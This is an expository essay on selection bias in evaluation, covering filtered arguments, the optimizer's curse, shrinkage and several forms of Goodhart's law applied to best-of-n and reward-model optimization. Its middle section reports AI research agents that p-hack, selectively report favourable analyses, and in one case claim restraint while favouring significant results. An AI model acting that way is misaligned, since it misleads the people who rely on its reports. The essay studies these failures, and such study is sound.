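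Sometimes the arguer shows several survivors but doesn't say how many passed in total. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, extended Ioannidis's formula to "at least r of n" positive studies. In the worked case with a hundred arguments, the extended formula gives a ratio of 1.8 if the arguer sets out to show five survivors and succeeds, and 31 if the target is ten. A reader who forgot about the other attempts and raised 2.7 to the fifth power would get 143 for the five survivors.

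When more attempts are made, more must succeed to give a conclusion the same support. For a hypothesis with prior odds of 1 to 10, Moonesinghe and colleagues found that at least three of ten studies, or six of fifty, must be positive for the hypothesis to have a 70% probability of being true. They stress that replication helps only if researchers report their results without selecting among them.

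### What a reader may infer from what is missing

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin example to show that the strength of a report as evidence depends on the rule for choosing what to report. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports all heads and only heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. A lone argument that survives the critic is like a report made under a third rule, where the speaker picks any three heads if there are at least three. The odds that the coin favours heads are then only 1.4 to 1.

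The same variation appears with a single published argument, using the values of A and B from the worked case.

| What the arguer did | Likelihood ratio of the one argument shown |
|---|---|
| Wrote one argument, which passed | 2.7 |
| Wrote 100 and showed one that passed | 1.006 |
| Wrote 100 and showed all that passed | about 1/4,000 |

When a reader expects to see every argument that passed the critic, a short list is evidence against the conclusion. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's confidence rises with each point a clever arguer makes, then drops when the arguer stops, because there are no more points to come. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on Gwern.net, makes the related point that a weak argument for a claim can reasonably lower a reader's belief in it once the reader allows for suppressed arguments.

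Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Someone who knows a debate well has probably already heard the best points on their own side, so they have little reason to imagine strong hidden evidence for it. Selected arguments are most likely to mislead a newcomer who hears only one side.

In economics, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant. The buyer assumes the worst about any missing fact, so the salesman gains by revealing any fact that is better than that. Only the worst facts are then worth hiding, which justifies the buyer's suspicion.

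In another version, the buyer has time for only k of the salesman's N facts. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. If the critic only accepts or rejects, the reader learns almost nothing from this inference, because 99 unseen arguments that are no better than one that passed could all pass or all fail.

Both versions assume that the buyer knows how many facts there are. Milgrom mentions that the number, N, could be random and unverifiable but doesn't explore this. In the later *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests sometimes give no clear result, so a seller with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, considers a sender who can prove each result he shows but can't prove that he has shown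 them all. An arguer who publishes one checked argument is in the same position, because inspecting that argument can't establish that it was the only one.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who can hide observations only by submitting a visibly smaller dataset, so the dataset's size can reveal that some are missing. The number of arguments would help readers in the same way if people normally published dozens at a time, but where they normally publish one, a single argument gives readers no reason to suspect that others were left out.

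### When the reader doesn't know n

A reader who knows that n = 100 can apply the right discount and avoid being misled, but can't recover the evidence that the missing verdicts would have provided. The discount leaves the conclusion about as likely as it was before.

A reader who is unsure of n should average the chances of seeing a survivor over the possible values of n, not average the likelihood ratios. Suppose that nine arguers in ten write one argument and the tenth writes a hundred, regardless of whether their conclusions are true. A survivor then appears with probability 0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.22 if the conclusion is true and 0.14 if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. If half the arguers write a hundred, the ratio is 1.09. Even a fairly small suspicion that an arguer is prolific lowers the ratio a lot, because prolific arguers nearly always have a survivor to show, while the others usually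 don't. When conclusions are equally likely to be true or false, the prolific tenth supply more than half of all the arguments that readers see. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), what a sender discloses can similarly change the receiver's belief about how many experiments the sender ran.

Language models can produce many candidate analyses quickly and for little money. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to the same data and chose one to report. The reports tended to agree with the assigned beliefs, and on the immigration question they did so even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

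An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The AI reviewer's pass rates didn't differ significantly between opposing beliefs. If reports for a false conclusion pass 86% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass can't exceed 1/0.86, or 1.16, even if the arguer submits only one report. The reviewers judged methods, and both sides could find methods that looked sound.

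In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often search alone produces a result by giving four agents simulated data with no real effects and asking for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a test chosen in advance. It would take about 15 independent tests to have a 54% chance of at least one significant result, and about 76 to have a 98% chance. These counts are only a rough guide to how much the agents searched, because analyses of one dataset overlap and the agents could choose which effect to look for.

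Agents don't always search this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which reviewers checked the agents' code and logs and found no hidden results, and the agents dropped attractive claims in favour of negative ones. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), prompts that pushed agents towards a conclusion changed one agent's stated verdicts much more than its estimates, and barely affected the other agent. But when agents do select among results, their reports may not disclose it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case where agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the others.

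A promise to make only one attempt is hard to enforce. In ordinary research, scientists can register an analysis before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model immediately and repeatedly, so a researcher could find a favourable setup before registering it. The paper proposes committing to the analysis before the next model comes out.

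Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require the reader to know n. They reset the agent and rerun it on random subsamples of the data. If it picks its original analysis more often when that analysis looks favourable, the choice depended on the result, and the size of the difference determines how much to correct the reported significance. One agent, GPT-6-Luna, reported that it was restraining its search but chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In simulations, the correction reduced false findings to nearly 5%, which the agents' own corrections had failed to do. The method doesn't correct for a person reading the agent's results and then changing the prompt.

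A philosophical argument has no dataset to resample, but a reader with access to the same generator and critic can generate a hundred new arguments for the conclusion and count how many pass. This gives the reader a full record, whatever the arguer has hidden. But interpreting the count requires knowing A and B, and for questions without an answer key, nobody has observed B, the rate at which arguments for false conclusions pass. Fourteen passes in a hundred favour the conclusion by 345 to 1 if B is 0.05, but by only 1.2 to 1 if B is 0.12.

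## Picking the top score when errors are random

Many critics give scores rather than pass-or-fail verdicts, and best-of-n keeps the candidate with the highest score. That score is more informative than a pass, but it tends to be too high. If a critic's scores have been right on average and the highest-scoring of a hundred candidates gets 9 out of 10, its quality is probably below 9, even if the critic has no blind spots.

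To see why, treat each score as the output's true value plus an error:

score = true value + error

The true value is how good the output really is, which the gold score represents in an experiment. The errors average zero and are independent of the true values and of one another. A critic like this is imprecise but doesn't favour any kind of output, like a fair examiner who marks some papers a little too high and others a little too low.

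### Why the winner's score is too high

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) explains that if someone chooses an output before seeing any scores, its score equals its true value on average. If they choose the output with the top score, that score is too high on average. An output can come first because it is good or because the critic overrated it, and usually both contribute. Outputs that the critic underrated are less likely to be chosen, so their negative errors don't offset the positive errors of the outputs that are.

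*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that each have a true value of 0. The errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each score averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the highest-scoring option and believes its score therefore overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

The same thing happens for any set of true values and any shape of error, provided the errors average zero:

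1. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the output that is truly best, because the winner has the highest score of all.
2. The score of the truly best output equals its true value on average, because which output is best doesn't depend on the scores.
3. The true value of the best output is at least as high as the winner's true value.

On average, then, the winning output's score is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors can change which output wins.

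The overstatement shrinks as the real differences between candidates grow. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly and varied the gap between them, but kept the errors the same. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation mistake that had made their original figures too low. With a gap of 1, the top-scoring option is truly the best 73% of the time, and its score is 0.54 too high on average (0.22 in the original paper). With a gap of 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. A top score is therefore most misleading when the generator's candidates are about equally good, because the critic's errors then determine most of the ranking.

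### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Thaler (1988) credits this idea to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, petroleum engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. The term "winner's curse" first appeared in that paper, according to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. The engineers claimed that companies had earned unexpectedly low returns "year after year" in early auctions of offshore oil leases, according to Kagel and Levin in *Winner's Curse*. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every bidder, but each company has its own estimate of how much is there, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win. So a company's estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported the engineers' hypothesis with a formal model and extended it to a wider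 range of auctions.

Thaler quotes the engineers as saying that a company should feel ill if it wins a tract against fifty others. If the 51 companies' estimates have independent normal errors, the highest is on average about 2.3 standard deviations too high.

In these auctions, many bidders estimate one value, so the differences between their estimates are entirely error. In best-of-n, each candidate has its own true value, so a high score partly reflects a high true value. Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse covers this second case, where one decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They present it as analogous to the winner's curse but broader, since it needs no rival bidders, and they name forerunners from 1974 and 1984. If a developer had a critic score the same output fifty times and reported only the top score, the differences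 between scores would be entirely error, as in the auctions.

Companies that run online experiments face the same problem when they use one experiment both to choose a website change and to estimate how much it helps. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the bias grows with measurement noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

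### The shrinkage formula

If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, there is an exact formula for how much of a score to believe:

expected true value = mean + (score − mean) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Here the mean is the average true value of the generator's outputs, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction at the end is the shrinkage factor, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality.

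To derive the formula, we measure everything from the mean and split the true value into k × score plus a remainder, choosing k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. This makes k the covariance of value and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is Var(value), because the error is independent of the value, and the variance of the score is Var(value) + Var(error). So k = Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)), which is the shrinkage factor. Jointly normal quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is, and the expected true value given the score is k × score.

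A quicker argument works when the two variances are equal. Value and error then have the same distribution around their means and affect the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the score's distance from its mean.

Best-of-n picks the winner from the scores alone, and the remainders are independent of the scores, so the winner's expected true value is k times its expected score. The table assumes that both variances are 1 and the mean is 0. Its last column gives the true value of the candidate that an error-free critic would pick from the same number of candidates.

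| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value with an error-free critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows from 1.09 with ten candidates to 2.29 with a thousand. The winner's true value still rises, so the best of a thousand is a better choice than the best of ten, but each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the last.

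The same model also gives the probability that a single output is correct. If an output counts as correct when its true value is above 2, the base rate is 2.3%. An output that scores 2.18 is correct with probability 0.10, one that scores 3.55 with probability 0.37, and one that scores 4.58 with probability 0.66. Each additional point of score multiplies the odds that the true value is 2 rather than 0 by 7.4, however high the score already is. Under these assumptions, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality, but this does not hold for some other error distributions.

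An output that scores 4.58 has an expected true value of 2.29 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so its true value lies between about 0.9 and 3.7 with 95% probability.

If a reader knows the winner's score, the mean and both variances, the number of candidates adds no information about the winner's true value. An output that scores 3.55 has an expected true value of 1.77 whether it was the only one or the best of a hundred. The same was true of repeated attempts at a task with a known base rate. A reader who doesn't know the mean can estimate it from the losing scores, but only if those are published too. If the other 99 scores average 2 instead of 0, the winner's expected true value is about 2.8, because the generator evidently does better on this task.

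### What the correction needs to know

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse generalizes this formula. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their procedure, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The decision maker assigns a prior distribution to the true values and another to the estimates given the true values, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value, and ranks the options by that value. The prior serves the same purpose as the base rate does for a critic that only accepts or rejects.

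The correction removes the disappointment but doesn't recover the value lost to the critic's errors. With a thousand candidates, a reader who applies it expects 2.29 and gets 2.29 on average, but an error-free critic would have picked an output worth 3.24. The correction usually doesn't change which output is picked, because shrinking every score by the same factor keeps them in the same order.

Shrinking the scores towards the mean can change the winner when the critic scores some kinds of output less accurately than others. Suppose the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on short proofs and 2 on long ones, and the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both. The shrinkage factors are then 0.8 for short proofs and 0.2 for long ones. A long proof that scores 5 has an expected true value of 1.0, while a short proof that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1.6.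 Best-of-n on raw scores would choose the long proof, and in general it favours the kinds of output that the critic scores least accurately.

The main difficulty is estimating how large the errors are. If errors average zero, a large set of scores gives the mean true value and the total variance, but not how much of that variance is error. A variance of 2 could come from a perfect critic scoring outputs that vary in true value, which makes the right shrinkage factor 1, or from pure noise in the scores of equally good outputs, which makes it 0. Estimating the error variance requires the true values of some outputs, or a second set of scores whose errors are independent of those in the first.

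Rescoring with the same critic measures only part of its error, because some errors will recur each time it reads the same output. Suppose that in the worked case half of the error variance changes between readings and half stays the same. Someone who measured the error by rescoring would find a variance of 0.5, count the other 0.5 as variance in real quality, and use a shrinkage factor of 0.75 instead of 0.5. They would expect the best of a thousand outputs to be worth 3.44 when it would be worth 2.29, which leaves half of the original overstatement in place.

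Knowing the true values of many outputs doesn't help enough if the correction fitted to them has the wrong form. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had a language-model judge score Python programs from 0 to 1 without running them, then ran the programs' tests to get gold scores. They used half of the problems to fit a correction from judge scores to gold scores that could never reverse the order of two scores. On the other problems, the correction reduced the average error by about 30%. But for the most overrated program in each set of 32 samples, it raised the average overstatement from 0.52 to 0.76. The judge underrated programs on average, so the correction raised its scores, including those that were already far too high. Best-of-n selects high scores, so overstatement in those scores affects it much more than the average error does.

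### Regressional Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant describe regressional Goodhart with almost the same model, in which the measure is the goal plus normally distributed noise. It is the optimizer's curse, described from the point of view of someone who has turned a measure into a target. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable, which is consistent with Smith and Winkler's remedy, because the remedy corrects what the reader expects but doesn't stop noise from affecting which output wins.

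Gao and colleagues state the shrinkage formula for reward models, with the proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent noise. They prove that the formula holds exactly when the gold score and the noise are both normal, and approximately when the gold score is normal and the noise never exceeds a small bound. They also note that if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, which makes the theory testable. In their experiments the gold score rose and then fell, so either the noise didn't meet these assumptions or another kind of failure was present.

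Reddy M and Karmakar express the best-of-n result through ρ, the correlation between score and true value. Measured in standard deviations, the winner's expected true value is ρ times its expected score. In the worked case ρ is 0.71, and 0.71 × 3.24 gives the 2.29 in the table. They simulated best-of-n with 20,000 trials for each setting, and the results matched the formula to within 0.011 standard deviations. A larger run, with up to 16,384 candidates, matched to within 0.007. These simulations confirm the algebra but don't show how real critics behave, because the simulated scores were generated to be normally distributed.

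The formula also gives the number of extra candidates needed to make up for an imprecise critic. In the worked case, the critic needs about 42 candidates to match the best of ten chosen by an error-free critic. Reddy M and Karmakar derive a simple approximation for large n, in which matching the best of n takes n to the power 1/ρ² candidates. It gives 100 here, and they found that it can overstate the requirement by as much as 24 times when n is small.

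When critics' scores weren't normally distributed, correlation was a poor guide to the value of their choices. A simple learned critic of short programs had a correlation of about 0.50 with the gold score, but at 4,096 candidates its choices had only 0.32 of the value of an error-free critic's choices. Language-model judges of Python programs had a correlation of about 0.12, yet at 32 candidates their choices had 0.74 of that value. Correlation measures agreement across all outputs and is sensitive to the scale of the scores, but best-of-n depends on how well the critic ranks the few outputs near the top. For the language-model judges, a forecast based on rank correlation and the actual spread of gold scores had a median error of about 4%. For the learned critic, even this forecast was off by about 14 percentage points. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to errors tied to particular features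 of the programs, and such errors aren't random in the sense this model requires.

### Causal Goodhart

The shrinkage formula describes selection among existing outputs. It can fail if someone changes the outputs to raise their scores, a failure called causal Goodhart.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly, even though length itself doesn't make an answer good. Optimizing against the reward model can then produce longer answers that are no better.

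Suppose a reward model scores answers by length alone, and length equals informativeness plus unrelated noise with the same variance. When the generator is under no pressure to write long answers, an answer that is 2 units longer than another is on average 1 unit more informative. Picking the longest answer therefore tends to select a more informative one, and the formula correctly predicts the average gain. Now suppose the developer tells the generator to pad each answer by 2 units. Every score rises by 2 and informativeness doesn't change, but the formula predicts that each answer is 1 unit more informative.

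Gao and colleagues expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their experiments, since in both the proxy score rises faster than the gold score. A developer can tell them apart by changing the answers directly, for example by padding a sample of them with empty sentences. If the padding raises their scores, the critic is rewarding length itself, and a shrinkage factor measured on unpadded answers will overestimate the quality of answers from any generator that has started to pad.

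## What very high scores show

When a critic's errors are random and normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. But people can check whether quality rises with score only for scores they have seen, and best-of-n with a large n picks outputs that score higher than almost anything in an ordinary sample. These outputs can be so unlike the ones people checked that the score no longer tracks quality, a failure Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. For example, a critic might give proofs credit for citing relevant theorems, which better proofs usually do. Among a million attempts, the highest-scoring text could still be one that cites a theorem in every line without proving anything.

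El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever they have already seen. The score used to rate the algorithm underestimated this attachment but otherwise matched the goal. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

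### The limit under top-score selection

Iyengar works out what happens to best-of-n as n grows. Sort the scores into bins from lowest to highest, and let R_b be the probability that one candidate's score falls in bin b or lower. All n candidates do so with probability R_b^n, so the best score lies in bin b with probability R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n. If the system breaks ties at random, the winner is then correct with probability c_b, the share of outputs in bin b that are correct. The probability that best-of-n returns a correct output is therefore

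P_n = sum over all bins b of (R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n) × c_b

As n grows, R_b^n shrinks to zero for every bin below the highest one that outputs ever reach, so P_n approaches the share of correct outputs in that top bin. For continuous scores, P_n approaches the limit of the share of correct outputs as the score nears the upper end of its range, if that limit exists.

When a critic only accepts or rejects, credibility is an average over everything that passes. When the highest-scoring output is selected, credibility depends on the few outputs with the highest scores, which can be better or worse than that average. Iyengar found examples of both using scores from Weaver, a system that pools many weak critics. On MATH-500, picking the highest score gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected the candidates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level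 science questions, the highest score was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection with a single judge call per candidate. He used 4 to 64 candidates, so these figures may be far from the limit as the number of candidates grows.

### A critic whose highest scores go to wrong outputs

Suppose that correct outputs have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The critic scores correct outputs higher on average, but its scores for wrong ones are more spread out. The likelihood ratio of a score y is its probability density among correct outputs divided by its density among wrong ones:

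likelihood ratio = 1.5 × exp(−(y − 1)²/2 + y²/4.5)

If the wrong scores instead have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio simplifies to exp(y − 0.5), which grows without limit.

| Score | Likelihood ratio, wrong scores spread 1.5 | Likelihood ratio, wrong scores spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.65 |
| 1.8 | 2.24 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 12.2 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 90.0 |

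With the wider spread, the ratio peaks at 2.2 near a score of 1.8, returns to 1 near 3.5 and then keeps falling. If half of the generator's outputs are correct, the probability that an output is correct is 0.69 at a score of 1.8 but only 0.12 at a score of 5, so a score of 5 is evidence of error.

Applying Iyengar's formula for continuous scores to these distributions, again with a base rate of 0.5, gives the probability that best-of-n returns a correct output.

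| Candidates | Winner correct, wrong scores spread 1.5 | Winner correct, wrong scores spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

With the wider spread, picking the highest-scoring output helps when there are only a few candidates. With a hundred candidates, the pick is less likely to be correct than a random output, and with unlimited candidates it is almost certainly wrong. An ordinary test of the critic would probably miss this. Fewer than 1% of outputs score above 3.5, so a labelled sample of a hundred would probably contain at most one of them, and among the rest, higher-scoring outputs would appear more likely to be correct.

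When both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger spread makes up nearly all of the outputs at high enough scores, whatever the averages. But the difference in spread can be too small to matter in practice. If the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, the ratio peaks at about 12 near a score of 5.8 and doesn't fall back to 1 until a score of about 11. Only about one output in two million scores above 5.8, so best-of-n would need millions of candidates before the reversal had much effect.

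### Light and heavy tails

The reversal depends on how often the critic makes very large errors, which is described by the tail of its error distribution. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential as x grows, and light if it falls at least as fast as some exponential. Human heights have a light tail, and financial returns have a heavy one. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which has a light tail, the chance of exceeding 2 is about 1 in 44, and the chance of exceeding 4 is about 1 in 32,000. For a heavy-tailed power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, the figures are 1 in 8 and 1 in 64, and each further doubling of x divides the chance by only 8.

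To see why tails matter for selection, suppose the error is independent of the true value and the system keeps every output that scores above a threshold T. An output with a true value of 0 gets through if its error exceeds T, and one with a true value of 2 gets through if its error exceeds T − 2. Selection favours the better output by the ratio of the second probability to the first.

With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the ratio is about 80 million at T = 10 and keeps growing as T rises. With exponential errors of mean 1, it is 7.4 at every threshold above 2, so raising the threshold further doesn't increase the better output's advantage. With the power law, the ratio is 1.95 at T = 10 and 1.06 at T = 100, and it tends to 1. At very high thresholds, the better output therefore has almost no advantage under the power law, because nearly every output that passes does so because its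 error is large.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of these results. The title refers to the score rising arbitrarily high while the average true value is no better than the original generator's. The paper proves two theorems about keeping only outputs that score above a threshold.

The heavy-tailed theorem gives conditions under which the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the average of all outputs as the selection threshold T rises. The error and the true value must be independent, and the true value must have a finite mean. The error must be "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large number about twice as often as a single error does, because one huge error usually accounts for the whole sum. The true value's tail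 must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of T.

The light-tailed theorem also assumes independence, and it requires the error's tail to fall faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. If the true value also has a finite mean and no upper bound, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough unless they are also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic's score equals the true value except on middling outputs, those with true values between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. Very high scores still come almost entirely from middling outputs, because a large error on one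 of those is far more common than a true value that high. As the scores rise, the average true value of the selected outputs tends to 1, the top of the middling range. The paper gives the limit as 0, but among middling outputs a higher true value still makes a very high score more likely. The two-normal example fails for a similar reason, since all its scores have light tails but the errors are larger on wrong outputs.

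### Why a KL penalty doesn't help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a generator against a reward model, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence from the original generator

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope that this keeps the generator close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate.

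Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can't guarantee this when scores have a heavy tail. If the original generator's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, however small, some generator reaches the target within the limit. This theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. To construct such a generator, choose a threshold T and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/T, for some constant c, without changing the relative probabilities of the outputs on either side. These rare outputs add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

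(c/T) × log((c/T) / P(original score > T))

and this shrinks to zero as T grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than T.

For the same power law with c = 10, the average score rises by about 15 at each of the following thresholds. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.15 nats at T = 1,000, 0.02 nats at T = 10,000 and 0.0003 nats at T = 1,000,000, compared with 1.4 nats for best-of-ten. At T = 1,000,000, only one output in 100,000 receives the enormous score. The other outputs are practically the same as before, so if the true value has a light tail, its average hardly changes.

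A penalty works much better when scores are normally distributed. Raising the average by r standard deviations then takes at least r²/2 nats, so a rise of 15 standard deviations takes at least 112.5. If the true value and the error are also independent, the optimum raises the average true value by its variance divided by β, so a weaker penalty always gives better outputs on average. Kwa and colleagues state a similar result for light-tailed errors, but it fails for some distributions they count as light-tailed. With exponential errors, the penalized objective has no upper limit when β is smaller than the average error, so no optimum exists.

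The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad generators exist, but it doesn't prove that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence, which might also improve the true value. They are more pessimistic about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. Once most of the average score comes from rare, extreme outputs, using the limited divergence to improve ordinary quality raises the score very little.

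Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a reward model standing in for true value, and deliberately added a heavy-tailed error to its score that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training algorithm adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its outputs consisted largely of that word, and the score passed a billion. They note that capping the rewards would have prevented this failure.

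They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose throughout. They then tested six combinations of three heavy-tailed error distributions and two distributions of true value. In five, the winner's true value peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then fell. They report that it peaked near 100,000 candidates in the sixth, which is beyond the simulation's stated range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never helped noticeably.

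### The tails of two reward models

To test whether real critics have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify because of one outlier.

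Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the study also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but its probability under the Llama model was about e^(−1340). Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from the Llama model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Selecting high-scoring ordinary outputs would raise the average far more for the same divergence. The search therefore found no sign of the enormous scores at low divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

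This evidence is reassuring but limited. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors, although heavy-tailed errors would normally produce heavy-tailed scores. Their search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and neither model is recent. A light tail also does not rule out harm from dependent errors, which Kwa and colleagues use to explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed under strong optimization.

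### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring outputs. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. Their main results cover the case where the error is independent of the goal.

With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential errors, the correlation reaches exactly zero, and the average goal among the selected outputs stops rising. With power-law errors, the average goal first rises towards 1, then falls sharply back to its average without selection. The correlation turns negative, so worse outputs tend to rank higher among those selected. This happens because an output with a lower goal needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the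 more the actual error exceeds it on average. If the density of errors falls as x^(−3.5) and the threshold is 10, selected outputs with a goal of 0 score 16.7 on average, and those with a goal of 1 score 16.0.

When both the goal and the error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal tends to 1 at very high scores. If the error's tail is heavy enough relative to the goal's, the correlation again becomes negative.

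El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their results to give a rough warning about how selective one can safely be. If the errors may follow a power law, a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal justifies keeping only about the top half of outputs, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limits are much less strict in some cases. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, selection becomes harmful only at around the top four-millionth of outputs.

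Correlation among the top scores can also understate how much a higher score is worth. If the goal and the error are independent and normal with equal variances, their rule gives a correlation that falls slowly to zero. By direct calculation, it is 0.71 over all outputs, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. Each extra point of score still predicts an extra half point of true value, as in the shrinkage formula. The correlation falls only because the top scores lie close together, so error accounts for most of the remaining variation in quality.

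*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) bases most of its definitions on how the average value of the goal changes as the selection threshold rises.

| Form | What happens as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score and goal stay positively correlated, and the goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
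| Weak | The average goal stays below its maximum | Bounded goal, power-law independent error |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | Error largest where the goal is smallest |

These definitions reclassify some earlier cases. The case where the goal and error are both normally distributed becomes benign. The case of a bounded goal with power-law errors was strong under the 2024 definition but becomes weak, because the goal's average returns to its unselected level rather than falling to its minimum.

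Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In their first case, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average goal among selected outputs is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

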